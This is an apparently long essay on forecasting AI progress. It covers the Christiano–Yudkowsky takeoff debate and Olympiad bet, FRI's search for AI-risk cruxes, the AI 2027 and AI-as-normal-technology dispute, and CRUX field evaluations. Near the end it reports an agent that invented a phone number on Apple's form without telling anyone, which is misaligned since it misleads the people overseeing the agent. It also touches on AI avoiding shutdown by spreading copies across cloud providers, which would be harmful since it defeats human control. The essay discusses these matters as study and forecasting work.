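In its second experiment, CSET asked a crowd to settle a disagreement among experts. In 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to settle their own disagreement by finding a forecast on which they would bet. Both worked on preventing advanced AI from harming people, Christiano at the Alignment Research Center, which he had founded, and Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he had co-founded. They agreed that AI could end in disaster but disagreed about how suddenly it would become powerful. The speed matters because a slow change would give people more warning and more weak systems to learn from.

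### Gradual and sudden takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky wrote his objections while reading the essay on 14 September 2021, and the two then discussed them. MIRI published the transcript that November (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

Christiano's model assumes that when many people compete to build something valuable, somebody usually builds a mediocre version before anybody builds an excellent one. AI that could transform the economy in several years should therefore come before AI that could do it in one, and would already be making a visible difference when the faster AI arrived. He could therefore say that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because the world would speed up sooner. He also expected progress in AI to become smoother as the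 field attracted more money and people.

Yudkowsky expected progress to become more uneven. In his model, AI crosses a threshold somewhere around human ability and then improves very quickly, perhaps because someone has found a better method rather than just spent more on an old one. Weaker systems might not change the economy much before then, so an ordinary-looking economy would be little reassurance.

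In a later discussion among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger of MIRI questioned whether the history of technology could decide between the models. He imagined two universes, only one of which has an algorithm, within reach of today's researchers, that can do science as well as a person without much computing power. He saw no reason why past inventions should look different in the two universes, which would make the likelihood ratio 1. This seems too strong. Other inventions can't show whether one particular algorithm exists, but if single ideas with enormous effects have been rare, that is a reason to start with a low probability for this one.

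Another objection concerned Christiano's claim that jumps are rare in crowded fields. A reader pointed out that a defender can choose the boundaries of the field after the event. The Wright brothers had few competitors in heavier-than-air flight, but many more if the field includes balloons and airships. If a gradualist always finds that a jump happened in an uncrowded field, no jump can disprove the claim. Platt's chemistry professor, who could explain a bond of any length, had the same problem.

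### Looking for a disagreement

The two models differ most in the last few years before takeoff. Yudkowsky thought that until then his own model would look like business as usual and Christiano's like smooth growth, and that both men would forecast the near future by extending the same straight trend lines. They would therefore give most near-term events similar probabilities, so those events would provide little evidence for one model over the other.

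Yudkowsky named some events that he thought more likely on Christiano's model than on his own. Fairly ordinary programmers might earn $10 million a year, somebody might spend $10 trillion on training a single AI model, or the world economy might double within a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect the programmer salaries, and he didn't expect the $10 trillion training run until after people had faced the main danger from AI.

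Christiano was happy to bet on rapid growth, but he and Yudkowsky could not find a good way to settle the bet. Christiano would win if the economy doubled over four years. Yudkowsky would win if takeoff came first, but he thought he might then have no time to spend the money. Christiano suggested paying out once the end looked close enough, for example when a year of less than 10 per cent growth was followed by a year of 50 per cent growth. He admitted that this was arbitrary, and that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending.

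Yudkowsky also had reasons to resist the exercise. He thought it was easier to predict where AI would end up than how it would get there. One defender compared this to knowing from physics that people would some day send a probe to the Moon, without knowing when, or what rockets would be able to do in five years. The defender added that if Yudkowsky had been able to forecast AI year by year, he would have been publishing such forecasts since 2010. Yudkowsky said he was more than 75 per cent confident in few predictions that weren't obvious to everyone. Christiano claimed to know how AI would develop along the way, so Yudkowsky thought Christiano should publish bold five-year predictions and build a record, with or without an opponent.

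Critics replied that nobody can check a view with no distinctive near-term predictions until it is too late. Yudkowsky's position is still coherent, because a hypothesis can be true even if it agrees with its rival about the next five years. But if his model predicts nothing distinctive about those years, then nothing that happens in them, whether dramatic or dull, is evidence for or against a sudden takeoff.

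### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found that they disagreed about mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest of six hard problems for secondary-school students, and the IMO Grand Challenge invited researchers to build an AI that could win a gold medal. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if an AI succeeded in 2024. When somebody told him that Metaculus put the chance of success by 2025 at about 8 per cent, he doubled it to "at least 16%". Christiano looked up old problems and medal thresholds and estimated 8 per cent. He put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025 at only 4 per cent.

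*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives Christiano's probability as less than 8 per cent and Yudkowsky's as more than 16 per cent that an AI built before the contest could win gold in one of those four years, under the challenge's time limits. Yudkowsky's own wording was slightly different. He had objected to the challenge's rule that the AI must be open-source, and had given his 16 per cent to the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. A system finished in October 2025, after that year's contest, might satisfy his wording but not Christiano's. On the page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market, Christiano called these two deadlines the largest point of confusion.

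The difference turned out not to matter. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI had reached gold-medal standard by solving five of that year's six problems. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. Neither system solved the sixth problem, so these results did not meet the condition of his separate 4 per cent forecast.

The bet was still weak evidence. If the two men's forecasts are treated as rival hypotheses, a gold medal has a likelihood ratio of 16/8, or 2, in favour of Yudkowsky. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, in favour of Christiano. Christiano put the credit at one bit for Yudkowsky or an eighth of a bit for himself, where each bit doubles the odds. Someone who had trusted the two equally would now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. Seven independent wins like this would push the odds past 100 to 1.

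Even 2 to 1 overstates how much the medal should shift beliefs about takeoff. A reader thought it far too large an adjustment given how little time either man had spent on the question, and suggested a ratio nearer 1.05 to 1. Christiano largely agreed. The ratio of 2 comes from the two men's probabilities, but neither had derived his probability from his model of takeoff. Another reader expected that most people in deep learning would put the chance above 16 per cent, and they could easily do so without sharing Yudkowsky's views.

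Christiano had explained in advance why the bet tested so little. He called it a test of "a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in. AI theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate, and it had attracted so little investment that a jump there would not contradict his claim about crowded fields. It also had little economic importance, and the two men were optimistic about similar methods. A former Olympiad medallist added that luck could decide the result, because five of the six problems in 2015 were of kinds that a specialised program might solve without much general ability.

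Yet Christiano also said that a gold medal would change his mind quite a lot. He expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 per cent, and of a sudden takeoff from 30 to about 50 per cent. These changes imply likelihood ratios of 2 and about 2.3. The second is hard to reconcile with his reasons for thinking the result would be weak evidence about continuity. An AI reached silver-medal standard in 2024 and gold a year later, which suggests gradual progress if it is evidence either way. Christiano had said that he would make none of these changes for a bronze or silver.

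He wrote that they had looked for other bets, including on claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but had found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". He wanted more bets. Their only one was on an event to which they gave different probabilities but which had little to do with their dispute.

### Twenty-two forecasters and eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) made a much more systematic search. In 2022 it had run a tournament on threats to humanity, in which the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a generalist with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments, gave 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion hardly changed the gap. The two groups often agreed about nearer events, though both gave too late a date for the Olympiad gold medal, which the experts expected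 in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035.

Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments, so FRI organised an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly through the foundation Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the 22 participants read, argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

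The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI had begun to receive from politicians and the public after the release of the language model GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had said.

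Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result, because in a survey at the end each side could summarise the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side used. This is good evidence against the theory that superforecasters would become worried if someone explained the problem to them. It is weaker evidence about debate in general, because FRI chose these people for how strongly they disagreed.

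### What a question is worth

The participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change somebody's view of the larger dispute. FRI wanted ones that would resolve by 2030. Participants spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 cruxes and about an hour on each of four, one of which ran to 2070. For each crux, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The researchers then calculated what each person's estimate of catastrophe would have to be if the event didn't happen.

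They scored the questions in two ways. The value of information is how much one person expects to learn about the larger question from the answer. If U is the catastrophe and C is the event in the crux, the formula is

VOI = P(C) × D[P(U given C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U given not C), P(U)],

where

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

D is the improvement in forecasting score that a person expects from using the new probability, p, instead of the old one, q, if p is right. A crux is therefore valuable if it has a reasonable chance of changing the person's estimate a lot. An event that would terrify someone scores poorly if they consider it almost impossible.

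The researchers scored each question as a percentage of the value of learning whether the catastrophe happens, which is the maximum. In their example, Alice puts the risk at 20 per cent. She gives an event a 35 per cent chance of happening, and her estimate would rise to 28 per cent if it happened and fall to 15.7 per cent if it didn't. A question about that event scores about 2 per cent, which made it one of the better questions for the concerned group. The median score for a person's own best question was 5.3 per cent in the concerned group and 9.5 per cent among the sceptics.

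The second measure, the value of discrimination, is two people's present disagreement minus the disagreement they can expect after the answer to the crux is known. The researchers measured disagreement as D(A, B) + D(B, A), where A and B are the two people's estimates. When the two gave the crux different probabilities, the researchers used the geometric mean of their odds. A positive value means that the answer is expected to reduce the disagreement, and a negative value means that it is expected to increase it.

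The table gives group medians for some of the cruxes, so the figures in a row need not come from the same person.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk if yes / no | Sceptics' risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| The computing needed for a top result falls a hundredfold within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 23.1% | 0.3% / 0.1% |
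| Three of five named safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

The question in the first row was the best crux for bringing people together. It asks whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude that leading models have all three abilities. This question, in its ten-minute or one-hour version, would reduce disagreement more than any other for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. For the median pair, it would remove about 5 per cent of the disagreement.

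The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics wanted to know what superforecasters would think in 2030, and the concerned group wanted to know what the safety researchers, including Christiano, would think. This is reasonable, since trusted people who change their minds have probably seen good evidence. But it also shows how little each group trusted the other's judgement, because learning the safety researchers' opinions had no value for the median sceptic. Faster economic growth, a favourite topic in public arguments about AI, had no value for the median member of either group.

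### Expected agreement

Rosenberg and colleagues described two imaginary participants to show what a good crux looks like. One puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 per cent and the other at 1 per cent, and each gives their own crux a 20 per cent chance of happening. The examples are separate, but it is instructive to combine them by supposing that both participants have the same event in mind.

| | Now | If the event happens (20%) | If it doesn't (80%) |
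|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |
| Gap | 24 points | 2.8 points | 29.3 points |

If the event happens, they will nearly agree, with only 2.8 points between them. But there is an 80 per cent chance that it won't happen, and then the gap will widen to 29.3 points. On average, the test would not bring them closer, because the expected gap is 0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3 = 24 points, the same as before.

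This isn't a coincidence. Suppose two people both give a signpost the probability p. The first person's risk estimate is A now, and will be A₁ if the signpost appears and A₀ if it doesn't. The second person's estimates are B, B₁ and B₀. Anyone whose probabilities are consistent must have a present estimate equal to the average of the possible later ones:

A = pA₁ + (1 − p)A₀

B = pB₁ + (1 − p)B₀

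Subtracting the second line from the first gives

A − B = p(A₁ − B₁) + (1 − p)(A₀ − B₀).

The right-hand side is the expected gap after the answer is known, and it equals today's gap. If one of the answers would make the sceptic the more worried of the two, the average size of the gap would be larger than today's. So when both sides give a signpost the same probability, the expected gap cannot shrink. The same problem arises with FRI's logarithmic measure, on which the expected disagreement between the two imaginary participants rises by about 30 per cent.

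The result depends on the rule that a consistent person cannot expect their estimate to move in a particular direction, because if they did, they should move it now. One of FRI's sceptics thought there was about an even chance that events over the next seven years would change his forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. He realised that his forecast must therefore be too low, and multiplied it by ten. The rule also means that someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can expect at most a 10 per cent chance of ever raising their estimate to 1 per cent, so most sceptics could not expect any crux to move them far.

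Two people can expect their estimates to move closer only if they give the crux different probabilities. In the median pair for the METR question, a sceptic with the alias Blake put the risk at 0.2 per cent and a concerned participant called Yael put it at 22.9 per cent. Blake gave the crux a 15 per cent chance of happening and Yael gave it 31.5 per cent. If it happened, Blake's risk estimate would barely change and Yael's would rise to 30.5 per cent, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4 per cent and the gap would narrow to about 19 points.

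The in-between probability was 22 per cent, and weighting the two gaps by it gives an average of about 21.7 points, down from 22.7. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.5 because they apply the 5.35 per cent reduction, which they measured on a logarithmic scale, to the gap in percentage points. Either way, the groups would not move equally towards each other, since nearly all of the narrowing comes from the chance that nothing happens and Yael becomes less worried.

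Yael and Blake also differ on how much improvement to expect. Using Yael's own 31.5 per cent, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. Using Blake's 15 per cent, it falls to about 20.9, because he expects her prediction to be wrong. Someone who expects a signpost to reduce a disagreement is expecting the other person to be surprised.

When two people give an event different probabilities, learning whether it happens can also be expected to widen their disagreement about the risk. Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30 per cent, gave a 20 per cent chance that three of the five safety researchers would halve their estimates. Riley's own estimate would fall to 15 per cent if they did and rise to about 34 per cent if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic who put the risk at practically zero, gave the event a 1 per cent chance and would not move either way. Claire's low figure brings the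 in-between probability of the event down to about 5 per cent, so the expected gap between their risk estimates grows from 30 points to about 33.

Participants also need to agree about what an event would mean. The concerned group gave a median 43 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year by 2070, while the sceptics gave 2 per cent. The lowest forecast in the concerned group was 15 per cent, above the sceptics' highest of 11.2 per cent. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control AI. The question would therefore be an excellent way to find out who forecasts growth better, but it would do little to settle whether AI is dangerous.

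### A crux that appears to have resolved

Most of the questions run until 2030, but one already appears to have an answer. The question in the last row of the first table was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or any of the unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both the Hilbert and Millennium lists. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A panel at Open Philanthropy has the final ruling, but the proof seems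 to meet the question's terms.

The sceptics had given this a probability of 20 per cent, twice the concerned group's 10. The likelihood ratio is 2, as in the Olympiad bet, but this time it favours the less worried side. Though astonishing, a solution hardly affects the main dispute. By the groups' 2023 forecasts, it would leave the median concerned participant's estimate of the risk at 20 per cent, against 23.8 without a solution, and the median sceptic's at 0.12 per cent, against 0.10.

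People may not react to events as they forecast. The participants had ten minutes to predict their reactions, and longer thought could reverse an answer. One crux described two disasters caused by AI, the second more destructive than the first. After about ten minutes, the median concerned participant expected such events to put the risk at 37 per cent. After about an hour, the median was 17 per cent, which meant that the disasters would reduce concern. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6 to 90 per cent. Several concerned participants also lowered their estimates during the project because of new interest in regulation, although the group had not expected policy questions to affect its estimates much.

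The METR question may also be hard to settle. A reader asked whether avoiding shutdown meant renting computers from several cloud companies, so that surviving copies could replace any that were switched off, or breaking into secure data centres, which is far harder. One sceptic objected that a model might have all three abilities "only barely" and never use them outside a test. A person who already fears AI will probably imagine a more alarming version of the event than a person who doesn't, so the two may be giving probabilities for different things. This is Duhem's difficulty again, since each prediction includes an assumption about what a positive result would look like.

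FRI asked about one crux at a time, so its results don't show how people would react to several surprises together. Its separate project on conditional trees deals with sequences of events. AI experts propose questions and estimate the probability of each answer given the earlier ones, and the researchers look for the tree that would be most informative about AI risk. These trees resemble the ones on Crick and Brenner's blackboards, but with probabilities on the branches instead of exclusions. The result about expected gaps still applies, because a tree is equivalent to one question with many possible answers. If two people agree on the probability of every path, the average gap between them at the ends of the branches can't be smaller than the gap they started with. But small disagreements about the probabilities at several forks can add up, which is the advantage of the larger portfolio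 that Christiano wanted.

The collaboration later appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). A workshop that year looked for similar near-term differences between two other camps. FRI had invited readers to suggest better cruxes but warned that no single question was likely to be much better. If two people already knew of an answer that would probably bring them together, they would disagree less today.

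The groups' longer forecasts suggest another reason why questions about 2030 did so little to settle the dispute. Both groups expected AI to surpass people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88 per cent in the concerned group and 90 per cent among the sceptics. They also gave similar chances, 40 and 30 per cent respectively, that AI would cause at least one of a set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years. But when FRI asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, the median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

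## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology: the search for predictions that differ

Two texts published within a fortnight of each other in April 2025 disagreed about AI much as FRI's two groups had. One was *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Scott Alexander and Romeo Dean. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) summarised it as a prediction that AI agents would beat humans at virtually every task within two years and that the United States and China would race to build them. The other was *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute and written by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, and expected its largest effects to take decades.

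### Two accounts of what limits AI

In *AI 2027*, the turning point comes when AI systems automate AI research. Each generation of AI then helps build a better one, and ability rises so fast that the usual obstacles to using a new technology no longer matter much. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think this could lead within a decade to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and even to Dyson swarms (vast fleets of solar collectors around the Sun).

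They expect only a modest acceleration before then. While AI does part of the research, the parts it can't do hold up the rest, as Eli Lifland and colleagues agree in their joint essay with Narayanan and Kapoor. A simple formula shows the effect. If the steps of a project follow one another, and AI does a share *f* of the work in no time at all, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f*).

If AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast. At 70 per cent it goes about 3.3 times as fast, at 90 per cent ten times and at 99 per cent a hundred times. The formula leaves out other limits, such as the computing power that experiments need, but it explains how an explosion could follow several fairly ordinary years.

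Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to a changed society into four stages. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and people change organisations and laws to make the most of them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and better AI mostly speeds up the early ones. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the benefits of modernising it would be enormous and obvious.

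Much of this is compatible with fast progress in laboratories. The two accounts conflict over what happens once AI can do nearly all AI research. *AI 2027* predicts that very capable AI will overcome the obstacles to its own use. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can't overcome them by improving its own design, because the obstacles lie outside it, in institutions, habits and the need to learn from the real world.

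### Two days at CSET

In July 2025 CSET, the centre that had run the Foretell experiments, hosted a two-day workshop to look for near-term predictions on which the camps strongly disagreed. Larsen and Kapoor attended, along with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. To their surprise, they found none. Carlini then drafted an essay about what the two sides had in common, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The essay appeared in November.

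| Shared expectation | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks | Some benchmarks are important evidence of how close automated AI research is | Benchmarks measure real ability poorly, so high scores won't make jobs easy to automate |
| In 2029 AI may still fail at tasks like booking a flight to Paris | Developers will probably fix such faults within ten years | This will probably take much longer |
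| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | They agree, "though only barely" | They don't expect it any time soon |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Something more important than any earlier technology will soon follow | AI will mostly follow the path of earlier general-purpose technologies |

Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI arrives, and that life will not be normal if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed in that case. Most of the remaining disagreement is therefore about whether and when strong AGI will arrive.

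When they published *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and Larsen's and Lifland's were both 2031, so each thought it more likely than not that strong AGI would arrive after 2027. Kokotajlo's median later moved to 2030, Larsen's to 2033 and Lifland's to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date, but expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

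Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into the same difficulty in 2021, because their models also diverged mainly at the end. The joint essay ends with a promise to keep looking for measurements that would distinguish the two futures early.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor won't write a scenario

Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained some of their doubts about this search in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025. They write that the *AI 2027* team often asks them what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will look much like 2025. The team then asks about 2035 or 2045, and treats the lack of a concrete scenario as a weakness in the normal technology theory. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such forecasting "is only a meaningful activity within" the *AI 2027* team's worldview.

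Part of their reason is that people and governments will choose how to use AI, and very different choices remain possible, including ones that lead to something like *AI 2027*. Their essay is a recommendation as well as a forecast. They also think technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects. Their best evidence is Kokotajlo's own record. They consider his 2021 essay, "What 2026 looks like", remarkably accurate about the technology, but its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he later conceded.

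This is a good reason to distrust a single long story about society, but it doesn't justify writing none. Chamberlin responded to the same uncertainty by preparing several forecasts. If the future depends on whether hospitals and courts change their rules, a forecaster can describe what 2030 would look like in each case. Narayanan and Kapoor were also forecasting when they said that 2027 would resemble 2025. The other side's complaint is fair, because a reader who doesn't know what normal technology should look like in 2030 can't tell whether the theory has failed by then.

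Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that new capabilities shouldn't count against their theory. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against it. When interest in their essay surged in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, they told their new supporters that this made no sense. Unlike most people, they rejected evidence that seemed to favour them, so their position is consistent, at least for ordinary product releases.

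But it can't hold for every advance. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that strong AGI will be in use by 2035. Its arrival would refute the normal technology view, so they can give that view a probability of at most 80 per cent. If a discovery raises the chance of strong AGI to 30 per cent, that limit falls to 70. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. They say this isn't a crux for them, but by the usual definition it is at least a small one.

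Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest argument is that forecasters should first get better at measuring the present. The two camps disagree even about how fast people are adopting AI now, and Narayanan and Kapoor observe that both have grown more certain as evidence has accumulated. Chamberlin would have recognised this growing certainty as a symptom of a ruling theory. Optimists note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that trying an app is different from changing how one works. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

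That example also supports the other side. GPT-5 chose automatically when to think, and use of the thinking models then rose dramatically, so a better product quickly removed a barrier that had lasted for months. An American Medical Association survey provides a more useful measurement. Most doctors said they used AI, but many uses were mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. That figure could serve as a signpost if both camps wrote down in advance what they expected it to be in, say, 2028.

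### Forecasting elections and persuading people

Narayanan and Kapoor made two concrete predictions about capability. They think there are few real-world tasks at which AI can far surpass people, as it has in chess. They predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't reward enormous amounts of calculation. In their view, a trained team with simple computer tools can already forecast nearly as accurately as the available information allows, and most of the remaining error is due to chance. Alexander objected that evolution never selected humans for forecasting accuracy, so there was no reason to think they had reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools and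 training as well as biology, so it can keep improving.

By 2026 AI had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots trailed by 20.03 points a question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put the gap at 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from luck, though four of the professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot. FRI reached a similar conclusion in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, an analysis of its own forecasting benchmark. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thought in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best humans, but by August 2026 he had changed his mind, as he explained in *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

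Other evidence is anecdotal and less reliable. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes a company founder who said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes him, but people whose bots lost money are less likely to talk about it, so the story is weak evidence of how well such bots usually perform.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes FRI's claim of parity. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, but its objections are specific. FRI compared new AI models with human forecasts from July 2024, which superforecasters had made largely alone and with little chance to revise. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about trained humans, particularly teams, which usually do better. FRI had also found that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation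 of 0.994 with the market prices it was given, so the model may mostly have been copying them. The Metaculus contest avoids the first problem because its professionals compete as a team in the same season as the bots.

None of this contradicts the prediction yet, because matching humans is not meaningfully outperforming them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander describes two possible outcomes. Humans may already be near the limit, in which case AI will level off at or slightly above them, or AI may go far beyond them. He gives the second outcome about 70 per cent and expects the answer within a year or two. Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, therefore has a near-term disagreement with *AI as Normal Technology*, of the kind that the workshop failed to find.

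Anyone who wanted to bet on this prediction would first have to define "meaningfully". Alexander imagines an event that will happen but that a good prediction market gives a 50 per cent chance. On his rough estimates, the best possible AI would on average give it a chance of between 54 and 62 per cent. He would find that exciting, but a sceptic could call it a small improvement. The two sides would also have to agree on which tools the human team may use. If the team may consult the best AI, it will seldom do much worse than that AI, and the prediction becomes very hard to refute.

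Even a clear result would test only part of the normal technology account. If AI forecast elections far better than any human team, that would weaken the claim that human ability is close to the limit in most important tasks. It would provide much less evidence about how quickly hospitals will adopt AI.

The persuasion prediction is harder to score. Measuring whether a chatbot changes people's opinions doesn't test it, because people can change their opinions without acting against their own interests. Researchers would need to agree on what those interests were, find an action that clearly harmed them, and give trained human persuaders the same chance to talk people into it. They could not ethically do this if participants had much to lose.

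### An app and a ten-day wait

In 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and a large group of collaborators began a different kind of measurement, called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can overstate or understate what AI can do. Developers can train AI on any task precise enough to score automatically, which inflates the results. An agent can also fail a benchmark because of a trivial obstacle, such as a test meant to keep out bots. They propose instead giving an agent one long, messy task in the real world, helping it past obstacles unrelated to the ability under study, and reading the full record of its actions.

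For their first task, they asked an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the bureaucracy than in the programming. The agent had to obtain certificates, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's questionnaires and deal with its reviewers. It made a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later.

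People had to step in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was because the agent lost track of its login details. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form and told nobody, which the researchers discovered only from its logs. The app has a sound switch that does nothing. The project cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on development and submission and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

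The result gives each account some support, so the likelihood ratio between them is probably close to 1. Administrative work of this kind is one of the barriers that are supposed to slow AI down, and the agent got through it with little help. But the agent could not make Apple decide faster, so its own work on the app took up less than 1 per cent of the elapsed time. The result is more informative about the shared expectation that agents may still be unreliable at everyday online tasks in 2029. It shows that an agent can do something much harder than booking a flight, but a single run can't show how often it would succeed.

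### Two unpublished research questions

The next CRUX experiment was closer to the main dispute, because it tested whether AI can do AI research. Agents already beat experts at some research tasks where the goal is to improve a score, such as training a small model faster. Ordinary research also requires deciding which ideas are worth testing and when to give up on one. AI-written papers have occasionally passed peer review, but reviewers are inconsistent, and developers can submit many papers and report only the successes.

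Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles its training data. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a supply of specialised chips for each question. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

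They rejected both, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. Before the experiment, the researchers had asked twelve of their coauthors what they expected.

| Outcome | Coauthors' expectation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance | Median chance of 30% | Neither paper |
| Minor findings of interest to the original authors | Median chance of 60% | Yes |
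| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected them | Yes |
| Technical errors the agent can't escape | 9 of 11 expected them | No, apart from one software bug that people fixed |
| Cherry-picked results | 7 of 11 expected them | None found |

The agents read the literature, repaired faulty computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but they dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data and settled for less interesting ones. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents could ask a separate AI for reviews, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

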